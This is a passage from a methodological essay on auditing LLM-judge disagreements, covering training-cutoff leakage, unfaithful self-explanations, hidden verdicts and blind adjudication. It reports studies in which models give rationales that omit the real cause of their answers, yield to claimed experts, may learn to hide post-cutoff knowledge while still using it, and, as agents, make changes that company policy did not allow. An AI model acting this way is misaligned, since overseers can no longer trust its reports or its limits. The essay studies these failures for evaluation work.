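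But putting events in order is easier than forecasting as if they had not happened. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models 477 forecasting questions and told them to use only knowledge from before 2023. The instruction closed 48 percent of the performance gap between questions whose outcomes the models could have seen and those whose outcomes they could not. The remaining gap was larger for reasoning models.

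This is a before-and-after comparison, so some of the remaining 52 percent may come from recency or a difference in difficulty. A second test by Li and colleagues is more convincing. On the same questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data reached about the end of that year, had a Brier score of 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September, scored 0.204. On questions neither could have seen, GPT-5.1 was slightly better (0.21 against 0.23). The test covers only one pair of models, but a difference in question difficulty can't explain the result.

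### Comparing instructions, search and training

*TEMPO* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) compared four ways to keep later information out of a model's predictions. Two Qwen models predicted athletes' salaries, court decisions and the ranking of companies by future share returns. One method used an instruction alone, and another added a web search with a date filter. A third, TimeSPEC, also checked the date of each claim the model made and had the model try again without the claims dated after the cutoff.

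The fourth method, TEMPO, retrained the model. For each training question, the model wrote several answers. If any of them cited information from after the as-of date, each answer's reward depended only on how many such claims it contained. Accuracy affected the rewards only when none of the answers cited later information.

The table gives the share of each model's claims that contained information from after the as-of date. Each cell lists the older model first. The control row gives the results for the instruction alone on cases decided after both models' training had ended.

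| Method | Share returns | Salaries | Court decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction alone | 5.4% / 12.7% | 8.1% / 11.9% | 2.2% / 2.1% |
| Date-filtered search | 9.8% / 6.8% | 18.2% / 3.7% | 3.2% / 4.0% |
| TimeSPEC | 1.7% / 1.5% | 2.6% / 0.7% | 0.1% / 0.8% |
| TEMPO | 2.5% / 2.4% | 3.7% / 1.7% | 0.7% / 0.6% |
| Control | 0.7% / 0.2% | 0.6% / 0.4% | 0.0% / 0.0% |

The instruction alone left clear leakage in every column, and adding a search increased the leakage in four of the six comparisons. TimeSPEC left the least leakage in five of the six. TEMPO came close to TimeSPEC and needs only one pass per case after training, but it works only for models whose weights the group can change.

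The table counts what the models wrote, and TEMPO rewards a model for not writing later claims, so a model could learn to leave them out while still using the knowledge. The share-return results give some reason for this concern. On that task's accuracy scale, 0.5 means no relationship between the predicted and actual rankings. After TEMPO training, the older model scored 0.625 on returns from around the start of the pandemic. The original model scored 0.476 in the control, which used returns it could not have seen. Zhang and Stadie take the difference as evidence of genuine forecasting from valid information, but unstated memories of 2020 or an easier set of companies would also produce it. Running the retrained model on the control cases would help separate these explanations.

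### Checking each claim in the rationale

*All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, which introduced TimeSPEC, also describes a way to audit a judgment for later knowledge. It has four steps:

1. Split the rationale into single factual claims.
2. Find the date on which each claim first became public.
3. Estimate how much each claim affects the prediction, by giving the model different subsets of the claims and recording how its answer changes.
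4. Calculate what share of the total effect comes from claims dated after the as-of date.

The third step uses the Shapley value to measure each claim's effect. Suppose model B's rationale for a bank contains three claims. The policy's definition of a breach and its list of contacts each have an effect of 0.1, and an April announcement of a 72-hour promise has an effect of 0.4. The leakage score is 0.4 / 0.6, or 67 percent, although only one of the three claims is from after the as-of date. If the announcement had no effect, the score would be zero.

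The audit gave few false alarms. When the models had only an instruction, the average leakage score was between 0.2 and 0.6 percent on 827 questions settled after the training cutoffs of all three models tested. On 1,942 older questions, it was 5.2 percent for Qwen3.5, 2.7 percent for Kimi K2.5 and 1.0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. With a date-filtered search, the score on the newer questions was 17 to 19 percent. This leakage must have come from the search results, because the models couldn't have remembered those outcomes.

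The audit's main limitation is that it looks for leaks only in the rationale. If model B's verdict of "meets" comes from the April announcement in its training data, but its rationale cites only a harmless sentence from the policy, the score is zero. When Li and colleagues told models to ignore later events, more than 98 percent of the written reasoning didn't mention any, but the forecasts were still suspiciously good. A high score is therefore a useful warning, but a low one shows only that the rationale contained no later information that mattered.

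Like Guo's critique swap, step three shows how the model reacts to text it is given, not how it reached the original verdict.

### Models trained only on earlier text

The safest solution is to use a judge that wasn't trained on any text from after the as-of date. Model A meets this condition for the March judgments because its training ended before 1 March. If the as-of date is many years ago, the only models old enough may be very poor, and some researchers have instead trained new models on text dated before a cutoff.

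For *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models with 1.3 billion parameters each, one for every year from 2013 to 2024. They selected web pages by the date a crawler had saved them, to keep out later edits. They also built new instruction-following examples for training, because the existing ones had been written by people or recent models and might have included later facts. Each new example could use only words from a source document from the right year, plus a list of common function words.

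A family like this can also measure leakage. Yan and colleagues had the models classify about 61,000 news headlines as good or bad for a company's share price, then compared a version that predated each headline with the 2024 version. The additional signal in the 2024 version predicted the next day's returns, with a significant effect of 0.264 percentage points per standard deviation. The versions share a design and a training budget, so they are easier to compare than two unrelated models. But the text added from the intervening years contains more than the outcomes.

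Point-in-time models are less capable than ordinary models of the same size. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (Kelly, Schwab and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger series of them, with up to 4 billion parameters, and calls their loss of performance very small. On one test of everyday physical reasoning, the largest model scored only about a point below Gemma 3 4B, an ordinary model of the same size. But its average over seven tests was 58.1 percent, compared with 69.2 percent for Gemma 3 4B and 58.5 percent for a Gemma model with a quarter as many parameters. On easy science questions, it scored 27 points below Gemma 3 4B.

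Date-limited models perform worse than today's best judges mostly because they are smaller and had smaller training budgets, not because of the date limit itself. DatedGPT does about as well as unrestricted models of similar size, but all of them do badly on hard material. On MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question, the 2024 version of DatedGPT scored 23.7 percent, which is no better than guessing. The models by Kelly and colleagues can process only 2,048 tokens, or about three pages. Neither series could judge the 400 policies reliably, because the models can't follow a long legal text, and this would cause more errors than leakage would.

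Dated training text can also include material from after its stated dates. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) mentions a model with a 1930 cutoff that could name the US president of 1936. Another, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, produced the phrase "Digitized by Google". Anyone using such a model should first test it on a few well-known later events.

### Evidence for a single case

Even if the group knew that leakage had improved model B's average Brier score by 0.05, it couldn't tell from that which forecasts had benefited. Suppose B gave a breach a probability of 0.7 and the breach happened. By the formula above, B's forecast without leakage could have been 0.4, with leakage moving it halfway to the outcome, or it could have been 0.7 already. More runs wouldn't distinguish these cases, because a remembered answer can be as stable across runs as a reasoned one.

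To label one divergence a timing artefact, the group has to show that a particular later fact changed the verdict. For example, model B passed two policies on both copies, while model A passed them on neither. In the March text of one policy, the organisation promises to inform customers "promptly", and in an April press release it promised to do so within 72 hours. The group should first confirm that nobody had published the 72-hour promise before 1 March and that it is not in the saved input. It can then ask B about the organisation without supplying the policy, and ask the same about invented organisations to see how often B's answers contain made-up promises of this kind, as Guo did with invented paper titles.

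If B reliably recalls the announcement, that makes leakage possible but doesn't show that it affected the verdict. For this, the group can replace the organisation's name and other identifying details with invented ones and run four versions of the March text:

| Text given to model B | "Meets" in ten runs |
|---|---|
| Real name | 10 |
| Invented name | 1 |
| Invented name, with the April announcement added | 9 |
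| Invented name, with older facts about the organisation added | 1 |

The first two rows show that the verdict depends on who the organisation is, but that could be because B is relying on a good reputation from before March. The last two rows make this unlikely, since the April announcement restores the verdict and the older facts do not. Together with B's recall of the announcement, this is good evidence for a timing artefact.

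The test can miss real leakage. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman cite research in which hiding company names worked for news headlines, but models could still identify the companies in longer documents. If B still passes the policy under an invented name, it may have recognised the text or may interpret "promptly" more generously than A does, so any leakage in that case remains unmeasured.

For a forecast, the later fact is often the outcome itself, and adding it to the prompt would change almost any model's answer. The third row would then be weak evidence, and the group would have to rely on the other rows and on B's recall. Vague background knowledge, such as a general sense that the spring of 2026 was bad for banks, is even harder to isolate because there is no single fact to remove or put back. Most suspicious forecasts will therefore stay unmeasured, with "the training data may include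 the outcome" as the reason. The group should leave them out of any estimate of model B's forecasting ability, even though it can't show that B remembered any of the outcomes.

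## Why the new model's explanation is not evidence of the cause

Asking model B why its judgment differs from model A's takes one call, compared with thousands for crossed re-runs, edited texts and invented names. The reply is usually clear and specific. Suppose model A passed an energy supplier's March policy and model B failed it. When the group asks B why, the reply is that section 7 exempts breaches unlikely to cause serious harm, that this exemption undermines the 72-hour promise, and that A overlooked it.

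The reply seems to answer three different questions:

- What is true of the case: does section 7 contain such an exemption?
- What caused B's verdict: would B have passed the policy without the exemption?
- Why do the verdicts differ: did A miss the exemption, or did A take it into account and pass the policy anyway?

Anyone can answer the question about section 7 by reading the policy. To find out what caused B's verdict, the group has to change the text and see whether the verdict changes. B's claim about A has the least support, because B never ran A's computation and has no access to A's weights or to any trace of how A processed the text. Its account of A is a guess based only on A's verdict, and on A's rationale if the group supplied one.

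Even B's account of its own verdict is less direct than it looks. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026), following earlier work by Sarkar, points out that a model generates an explanation by the same process as an answer, without access to information about that process. If the group asks B in October to explain a verdict from September, B has no memory of the run and writes a new text based on the old input and verdict.

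### Why a rationale nearly always fits its verdict

Models tend to produce a rationale and verdict that fit together whichever they write first, so the fit isn't evidence that the rationale gives the cause, even though people tend to trust it. If the verdict comes first, the model continues from it and is unlikely to write a rationale that contradicts it. If the rationale comes first, the model picks the verdict it leads up to. A rationale written first can therefore influence the verdict, but it may still omit whatever led the model to write that rationale.

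In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two applicants was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74 percent of the time. Its explanations often cited skills, character and age, but never gender. When the researchers swapped the genders and left everything else the same, GPT-3.5 chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70 percent of the time, and again never mentioned gender. Each explanation was plausible by itself, and the influence of gender became apparent only after the swap.

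### Comparing the cited reasons with the ones that move the answer

Matton and colleagues turned this idea into a general test. A second model lists the concepts in a question, such as the applicants' ages, and rewrites the question with one concept removed or changed. The tested model answers each version 50 times. The effect of an edit is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved:

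effect = Σ P_edited(y) × log(P_edited(y) / P_original(y))

The sum runs over the possible answers *y*, and the effect is zero if the edit changes nothing. If model B passes a policy in 90 percent of runs, and removing one sentence lowers that rate to 20 percent, the effect of that sentence is 1.36 with natural logarithms. If removing the postal address instead lowers the rate to 85 percent, the effect is 0.01.

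The researchers also count how often the explanations cite each concept. Their faithfulness score is the correlation between the two, so a score near 1 means that the model mostly cites the concepts that move its answers. They tested three models on 30 questions about social stereotypes and 30 medical exam questions:

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotype questions | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
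| Medical questions | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The scores are uncertain (the 90 percent interval for GPT-4o on the medical questions runs from 0.05 to 0.65), and all three models are old. Individual questions are more informative. In one, a rich man and a low-income man were helping at a bake sale. The low-income man asked for help with the measurements, and the rich man double-checked the oven temperature. When asked which of them was generally incompetent, GPT-4o almost always answered that this was undetermined.

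| Concept | Effect on GPT-4o's answers | Explanations citing it |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks the men were doing | 0.03 | 100% |
| Their wealth | 0.64 | 0% |

GPT-4o's explanations cited the ambiguity of the two tasks as the reason for not choosing between the men. The tasks were ambiguous, but when the researchers removed the mention of the men's wealth and left the tasks unchanged, GPT-4o frequently named the man who had asked for help. Matton and colleagues suspect that safety training makes the model refuse to choose when a question mentions social identity.

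The medical questions produced similar cases. For one patient, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's explanations always cited her vital signs on arrival, which had an effect of 0.07, but never her mental state on arrival, which had an effect of 0.32.

### Similar reasoning for opposite answers

If a model's rationale revealed the cause of its verdict, its reasoning should differ when the verdict changes. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, tested this on eight model configurations with 200 factual questions, each paired with a document that gave a wrong answer. For the 100 questions about obscure subjects, each model worked under two sets of instructions. In one, the model's own answer came first and the document followed as a new source. In the other, the model was instructed to rely on its own knowledge because the document might contain errors.

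In 71 cases, the same model followed the document under one set of instructions and rejected it under the other. Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "the document says" from the reasoning and measured how similar the remaining texts were, with 1 as the closest possible match. Similarity averaged 0.784 for reasoning behind opposite answers, compared with 0.817 for reasoning behind the same answer and 0.140 for reasoning about unrelated questions.

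One question asked for Tsutomu Seki's occupation, and the document called him a politician. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted this once and rejected it once. Both times it wrote that Seki was an astronomer who had co-discovered a comet in 1965 and taught guitar, so a reader could not have predicted its answer from those facts alone.

Two texts about the same person will resemble each other whatever they argue, so the high similarity doesn't prove that the reasoning had no influence. The study is also correlational, and GPT-4o was an exception because its reasoning changed noticeably with its answer. In the three configurations that exposed their internal reasoning, the texts for opposite answers differed somewhat more than in the published version, mainly for Gemini. On obscure questions, the models rated their own confidence slightly higher when they had known the fact beforehand, but this accounted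 for only about 2 percent of the variation.

### Judges that react to labels

A rationale can also reflect information that has nothing to do with the quality of the case. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had five small open-weight models compare pairs of summaries. In most of the experiments, a single language model had written both summaries, with the same content in different words, so neither deserved to win. The researchers varied only the labels, which attributed one summary to a language model and the other to older software. They tested each judge under every condition, including no labels, swapped labels and a meaningless badge, so they could compare its results with and without labels.

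A swapped label could affect the rationale even when it left the verdict unchanged. About 43 percent of Mistral's explanations and 25 to 35 percent of Llama's leaned towards the label, according to an automatic measure of wording. For the other three judges, the share was at most about 10 percent.

In the condition most relevant to a re-run, the judge first decided with swapped labels and then learned the correct ones. Between 76 and 85 percent of the verdicts changed, although the summaries were the same. Telling the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding barely helped, with 76 to 82 percent still changing. Only 5 to 22 percent changed under a stricter procedure, in which the judge had to write notes with quotations for each criterion before giving any verdict, and then score the summaries using only those notes.

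These rates are probably much higher than they would be for the 400 policies. A judge has no good reason to keep its first choice between two equivalent summaries, and no condition repeated the question without new labels, so some verdicts might have changed even without them. The stricter procedure also produced far more ties. Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals. Still, the experiment is a clear warning that information from outside the text can change a judge's verdict on a case.

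### Hiding the original verdict during the re-run

Model A's verdict on a policy is also information from outside the text. Model B's verdict is no longer an independent second judgment if the prompt includes A's verdict and asks whether B agrees.

*When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (Tang and Lin, 2026) tested how disagreement affects five models' answers to 1,989 yes-or-no questions from medicine, science and contract law. Each question came with an excerpt meant to settle the answer. After answering, the model received one of three follow-ups. The first only asked it to reconsider. The second added that another assistant disagreed, and the third that an assistant specialised in the field disagreed, both without giving a reason. GPT-4o mini abandoned 10.0 percent of its correct answers when another assistant disagreed and 16.9 percent when a specialist assistant did. Disagreement from a specialist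 lowered the accuracy of all five models, by 1.9 to 16.1 percentage points.

A model that corrects most of its errors can still lose accuracy in this way. Let *a* be the share of answers that are correct at first, *b* the share of wrong answers the model changes, and *h* the share of correct answers it changes. For yes-or-no questions,

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × b − a × h

Accuracy rises only if b/h is greater than a/(1 − a), where a is the model's starting accuracy, b is the share of wrong answers it corrects, and h is the share of correct answers it abandons. A model that starts with 90 percent accuracy must be more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to abandon a correct one. In one test, GPT-4o mini started at 91.8 percent and received a short argument for the opposite answer, attributed to an expert. It corrected 70.0 percent of its errors but abandoned 27.7 percent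 of its correct answers, so its accuracy fell by 19.7 points (0.918 × 0.277 − 0.082 × 0.700).

That test is also the closest to showing B an old verdict, because the model did not see its own earlier answer in the conversation. Tang and Lin used the same argument twice and changed only the description of its source. Calling the source an expert made three models depart from their original answers 4.4 to 5.6 points more often. For four newer models, the average increase was 2.0 points (95 percent interval 0.7 to 3.3). But models differ a great deal. In another test, Claude Opus 4.8 hardly ever changed its answer and lost no accuracy.

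None of these experiments showed a new judge its predecessor's verdict, so applying the results to the 400 policies is an inference. The likely harm is false agreement. Suppose B would disagree with A on 60 policies if it judged them on its own, but seeing A's verdicts leads B to match A on 20 of them. The group would count 40 divergences and treat the other 20 policies as confirmed by a second model. The description of A would matter too. When Tang and Lin added that the expert might be wrong, Claude Sonnet 4 changed 1.4 percent of its answers instead of 7.8 percent, so B might react differently if A is called "the previous version" rather than "our validated judge".

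The group should therefore hide A's verdict and rationale until it has stored B's. In practice, this takes some care:

- Start a new conversation for each policy, with no messages from the March run.
- Remove verdicts from file names, comments, worked examples and any folder the model can search.
- Ask B to judge the policy, and do not ask it to "review" or "double-check" an existing result.
- Ask about the difference from A only in a separate request, and never count a changed mind in that request as B's verdict.

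The request for a rationale also has to be the same for both models. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite evidence that asking a model to explain itself can make its answers less accurate. If only B had to explain its verdicts, that instruction could cause some of the divergences.

### What explanations are good for

Rationales may still help people predict a model's answers. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 people saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a modified version, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. The explanations raised accuracy from 61.4 to 63.4 percent and raised confidence much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

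Language models doing the same task gained more from the explanations, about 30 percentage points on average for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. They could also decline to predict, so part of this gain may come from guessing more often. The explanations generally made the models less likely to assume that the original answer would carry over to the new question.

According to the participants' notes, an explanation helped most when it stated a rule that GPT-4 also applied to the modified question. It helped little when the modification changed a condition that the explanation hadn't covered. Some explanations misled people. One participant read a comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs, concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

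Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that explanations can be valuable even though their faithfulness is questionable. They suggest treating an explanation as an argument that a person can evaluate. For example, a model could list the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. But they also warn that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

Both positions make sense for the 400 policies if the group separates what a policy says from what caused B's verdict. The statement that section 7 contains an exemption is useful if it is true, even if the exemption didn't affect the verdict. But if the group rewrites its prompt to make B ignore exemptions, it is assuming that the exemption caused the verdict. If the explanation is unfaithful, the new prompt would target the wrong cause.

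### Turning a rationale into something to test

The group can use B's rationale as a list of things to check:

1. Split the rationale into single claims, and mark each as a claim about the policy, about B's verdict or about model A.
2. Check every claim about the policy against the saved input and the original document. If B writes that something is missing, somebody has to look through the whole text.
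3. For each reason B cites, write down an edit that should change the verdict if the reason mattered. Make that edit alone and run both texts at least ten times.
4. Run the same texts on model A if it is still available. Without A's results, the test can explain B's verdict but not the difference between the two.

If the rationale states a general rule, the group can also test that rule on other policies. Suppose B writes that an exemption for harmless breaches always defeats a 72-hour promise. The group can predict how B will judge other policies with such an exemption, then compare the predictions with B's verdicts.

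Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, had three models decide whether two database records described the same thing and rank the fields by their importance for the decision. Rankings for the same pair of records often changed when the researchers worded the prompt differently, even at temperature 0. Rank agreement was often between 0 and 0.5 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.1, and averaged about 0.6 for ChatGPT-5.

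The rankings were still good enough to guide a search. Teofili and colleagues took the fields that appeared most often in a model's answers to three prompts, then tested only those fields by editing the records. This produced explanations about as good as those from a full search, with as little as a tenth of the computation. The group can likewise start by testing the reasons that appear most often in the rationales from B's ten runs. It should also test some passages that those rationales never mention, because GPT-4o's explanations never cited the men's wealth.

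Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that editing has its own weaknesses. Answers vary between runs, and even removing a comma can change one. An edit can also make the text unnatural, and a model may answer from its training data even when the relevant passage is gone. Repeat runs, a control edit to an irrelevant passage, and the test with an invented name address most of these problems, but they do not make the result certain.

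### A reason that is true but makes no difference

The energy supplier's policy shows how the procedure works. Section 4 promises to tell affected customers "within 72 hours of confirming a breach". Section 7 does contain the exemption that B described, so B's claim about the text is true. The group then runs five versions of the March text on both models:

| March text | Model A: "meets" in ten runs | Model B: "meets" in ten runs |
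|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 10 | 0 |
| Exemption removed | 10 | 0 |
| "Confirming" changed to "discovering" | 10 | 9 |
| Both changes | 10 | 10 |
| Exemption moved next to the promise | 10 | 0 |

Removing the exemption leaves B's verdict unchanged. This alone doesn't prove that the exemption was irrelevant, because the exemption and the word "confirming" could each have been enough to make B fail the policy. The third row makes this unlikely, because B passes the policy in nine runs out of ten once the 72 hours start when the company discovers the breach, even with the exemption still in the text. If B had failed that version and passed only the one with both changes, the exemption would have been a cause that removing it alone didn't reveal.

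B's verdict therefore depends on when the 72 hours start, a factor absent from its explanation. The two models differ on this point, because A passes the policy with either wording. B's claim that A overlooked the exemption also looks doubtful. If A had missed it in section 7, moving it next to the promise would probably have changed at least some of A's verdicts. A may still give the exemption no weight wherever it appears, but that would not be an oversight.

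The test does not show whether a policy with this wording meets the criterion, so the divergence is still unmeasured. The exemption could be a good reason to fail the policy, even though it played no detectable part in B's decision.

### Asking a third model to explain the difference

A third model, C, didn't run A's or B's computation either, so it can't observe what their verdicts depended on. This is true even though C may seem more neutral because it hasn't given a verdict. If the group gives it the policy, the two verdicts and the two rationales, C can compare those texts and suggest a plausible reason for the difference. In the example, if both rationales left out the word "confirming", C would probably repeat B's explanation about the exemption.

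Labels in the prompt can also mislead C. If the prompt calls A "the old model" and B "the upgraded model", C may favour B's account because of those names, just as labels have influenced other judges. Several models may agree on an explanation only because they rely on the same rationale. Guo's critique swap doesn't show what the original verdict depended on either.

The group can test whether C's explanation is evidence of the cause by swapping the verdicts. It tells C that A failed the policy and B passed it, leaves out the rationales, and asks for the reason again. If C explains the invented difference as convincingly as the real one, its explanation carries no information about the cause. C can still help find passages that people have missed, and the group can add edits to those passages to the list it runs on A and B.

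## Showing that a judgment is wrong

The edits to the energy supplier's policy showed what model B's verdict depended on, but not whether that verdict was correct. To label either model's verdict a defect, the group needs evidence from outside both models. The table lists four kinds of such evidence from strongest to weakest, ranked mostly by how little each depends on interpretation.

| Evidence | Example | How it can mislead |
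|---|---|---|
| Deterministic check | date arithmetic shows that the promised deadline is longer than 72 hours | the check may cover less than the criterion does |
| Source document | an annex contains the promise to customers | the group may have the wrong version |
| Resolved outcome | the bank reported a breach in May | one outcome rarely refutes a probability |
| Blind adjudication | two data-protection lawyers read the policy without seeing the verdicts | both may misread it |

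### Checks that need no interpretation

A deterministic check is a calculation or comparison that gives the same result every time. Suppose a company's policy is to give notice "within three working days" and model B passes it. If the company discovers a breach at 5 p.m. on a Friday, three working days end at 5 p.m. on Wednesday, 120 hours later. B's verdict is wrong, regardless of its rationale.

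The check has to test the specific error being claimed. If B quotes a sentence that a text search can't find in the saved input, the quotation is invented and the rationale contains an error. The policy may still make the promise in other words, so somebody has to read it to find out whether the verdict is wrong too. A parser fault is easier to prove. If the raw output is "meets" and the spreadsheet has "does not meet", the stored verdict is not the one the model gave.

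*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compared a simple rule with LLM judges. AI agents handled 2,160 simulated customer requests to an airline and a retailer, and could change the company's database. The rule checked only whether the task called for a change and whether the agent made one. Two people independently labelled 120 of these episodes and confirmed 11 in which the agent had made a change that company policy did not allow, such as cancelling a reservation.

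The rule caught all 11. The main LLM judge passed 10 or 11 of them, depending on the setup, even when it had the policy document. A judge built on a stronger model passed six. With the policy document, the stronger judge caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct episodes. The main judge had repeated its verdict 98.2 percent of the time, so rerunning it would not have exposed the problem.

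Applying the rule requires knowing in advance whether a task calls for a change, which a company handling real requests usually doesn't know. The rule would also pass an agent that cancelled the wrong reservation, because the task called for a change and the agent made one.

### Documents and outcomes

When a criterion is about what a document contains, the document settles whether a judgment is wrong. Without it, even a good judge is close to guessing. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested how well LLM judges detect hallucinations with and without the source document, using balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 0.5. The best judge without the document scored 0.587, and the worst judge with it scored 0.775. People need the document just as much, and for a judgment as of 1 March they need the copy from that date rather than the current website.

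An outcome is good evidence that a judgment is wrong only if the criterion is about the outcome. If a bank takes ten days to tell its customers about a breach in June, it has broken any promise to tell them sooner, but its March policy may still have contained that promise.

A single outcome proves little about a forecast unless the model gave a probability of 0 or 1. A forecast of 0.3 is compatible with both a breach and no breach. If model B gave each of 100 banks a 0.3 probability of a breach and 60 of them reported one, B's forecasts were too low as a group, provided the breaches had no common cause. This doesn't show which individual forecasts were wrong.

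### Blind adjudication

When the criterion needs interpretation, experts in the field have to decide. The group could ask two data-protection lawyers to read each disputed March copy against the criterion. Each lawyer writes down a verdict, the passage it rests on and a reason, without seeing the models' verdicts and rationales or the other lawyer's answer. The group should mix in some policies on which the models agreed, so that the lawyers don't assume every policy is disputed.

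Adjudication can produce a clear result. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, compared the classifier Jev with GPT-6 Astra and had people check the disputed benchmark labels blind. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult questions with objectively correct answers, the adjudicators sided with GPT-6 on 57 of 69 disputed items and with Jev on one. A dispute over the wording of a policy may well be less one-sided.

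Checks that aren't blind are hard to interpret. For *MemToC* (2026), a benchmark on conflicts between a model's memory and its tools, two language models labelled cases from a file that also showed the human labels, so any agreement could have come from copying. The researchers then tried a blind run, but it failed to meet the standard they had set beforehand, which was to find at least 60 percent of the 15 defects that people had confirmed, with no more than 30 percent false flags.

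The rule for settling disagreements between adjudicators also matters. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), two adjudicators first worked without seeing each other's decisions, then discussed the cases with the dataset's labels and two models' predictions in front of them. If they still disagreed, the final label was the majority among the adjudicators' two labels, the dataset's label and the two models' predictions. With only two possible labels, the models' answer became the final label whenever the adjudicators disagreed and the models agreed, which makes this rule a poor way to find out whether the models were right.

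If the group uses a model to help check another model's output, it should hide which model wrote each output. The direct evidence for this precaution is weak. In *Identity-cued scoring asymmetry in LLM verification of realist CMO extraction* (Søfteland, Kvernebo and Bhatti-Søfteland, 2026), five models extracted causal explanations from a published evidence review. One model from each of the five families then scored the extractions, with cues to which model had written each one. Four of the five scorers at first appeared to favour their own family. After the scores were adjusted for each scorer's strictness, the effect was smaller than the scorer's variation between repeat runs for three of the five, and unclear for the other two.

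This preprint has not been peer reviewed, and its main comparison can't separate the effect of a name from that of a familiar writing style. Hiding the names is still sensible because it takes almost no effort and labels have changed judges' verdicts in other experiments.

### Why a majority of models is not on the list

A vote among models would be strong evidence if their errors were independent, but models often make the same mistakes. If the average correlation between the errors of *n* judges is ρ, their votes carry about as much information as

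n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. For the ten open-weight judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ρ was 0.206, so ten votes were worth about 3.5, even when they were unanimous. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) puts the value of nine judges from seven model families at 2.0 to 2.5 votes. A third model that sides with A against B may simply have misread the policy in the same way as A.

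Models are useful for finding cases that people should examine, though many of their reports are wrong. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) examined 48 faults that a judge had reported in tables extracted by software. In a blind check, the study's author classed eight as real and five as partly real. Another 34 contradicted the correct table, and one could not be verified. In *MemToC*, the blind run flagged 19.0 percent of 200 cases that nobody had inspected, while people had confirmed defects in only 5.1 percent of the cases they had inspected. The two sets of cases may differ, but a flag does not confirm a defect.

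### Where the fault can lie

Evidence of an error doesn't always show its source. The error can be in either judgment, the pipeline, the reference answer or the criterion. The criterion can be at fault if its wording allows two readings and each model used a different one.

A faulty pipeline can affect the people who check the verdicts as well as the judge. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, used a language model, the "inspector", to grade other models' solutions to school mathematics problems in eleven languages. Native speakers reviewed 179 of the solutions. They disagreed with the inspector about whether the final answer was correct in only four cases, all because of truncated text. In two of these, the software that prepared the review copies had cut the solution off after about 4,000 characters, so the reviewers never saw the answer. Counting human "corrections"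 would have recorded these two cases as inspector errors.

*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) compared an LLM judge with a human annotator on the details of literature references. Of their 102 disagreements, 66 came from two similar differences in how they read the guideline. For example, when one entry gave the identifier of a preprint and the other gave that of the published article, the judge called this an error and the annotator called it a partial match. Such a disagreement doesn't prove either verdict wrong. The divergence remains unmeasured until the group has clarified the criterion and judged the case again.

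Beesetty also found a reference answer that was wrong for the translated question. The problem asks what percentage of some puppies have spots. In English, 702 of the puppies are "puppies with spots", and the answer is 801/900, or 89 percent. The Bengali and Chinese translations omit "with spots", so the correct answer becomes 99/900, or 11 percent. None of the twelve models gave the reference answer in either language.

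The inspector and native speakers both reviewed 32 Bengali and Chinese solutions to these problems. The inspector concluded that the models had noticed a detail and then dropped it in 27 of them, but the native speakers reached that conclusion in only four in one round of review and eight in the other. Beesetty found the fault only by tracing the disagreement back to individual items. An automatic comparison of the numbers in each translation had missed it because all the numbers were still there.

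### When the reference causes the disagreement

Ghaleb (2026), in *Doc2CI*, examined by hand why models differ. Sixteen models wrote configuration files for continuous integration, which automatically builds and tests a program after each change. The tasks and reference answers came from the official documentation of four services, and software scored how closely each file resembled the reference. On 852 tasks, the best model scored at least 0.72 and the worst at most 0.35. Ghaleb randomly selected 86 of these tasks and reviewed the best output and the two worst for each.

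| Main cause of the difference | Cases |
|---|---|
| Outputs differed in how complete they were, and the reference matched only one | 51 |
| At least one output was broken | 18 |
| The reference was not a continuous-integration configuration | 15 |
| Both outputs were valid but had different forms | 1 |
| The task allowed several correct answers | 1 |

In a typical case from the first row, the reference was a single line about permissions. GPT-4o wrote only that line and scored close to 1. Two other models put the same permission into a complete, valid file and scored close to 0. Ghaleb attributes 68 of the 86 cases, all except the broken outputs, to the benchmark or to how complete the outputs were, rather than to differences in ability.

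That count is open to some dispute. The prompt asked for a configuration that was both "minimal" and "valid", but a fragment can be minimal without being a valid file on its own. A model that wrote a full file put validity ahead of minimality, so the failure is partly a problem with the criterion. The reviewers also worked together on these cases, so there is no measure of how often they would have agreed independently.

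The shares apply only to extreme disagreements. In a separate sample of 385 outputs that Ghaleb had not selected for disagreement, 77 percent of the problems were model errors and 15 percent came from the task description or the reference. When one model matches a human label and another is far from it, the group should check the label early, but it shouldn't assume that most divergences come from bad labels.

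### When the order of the tests decides the result

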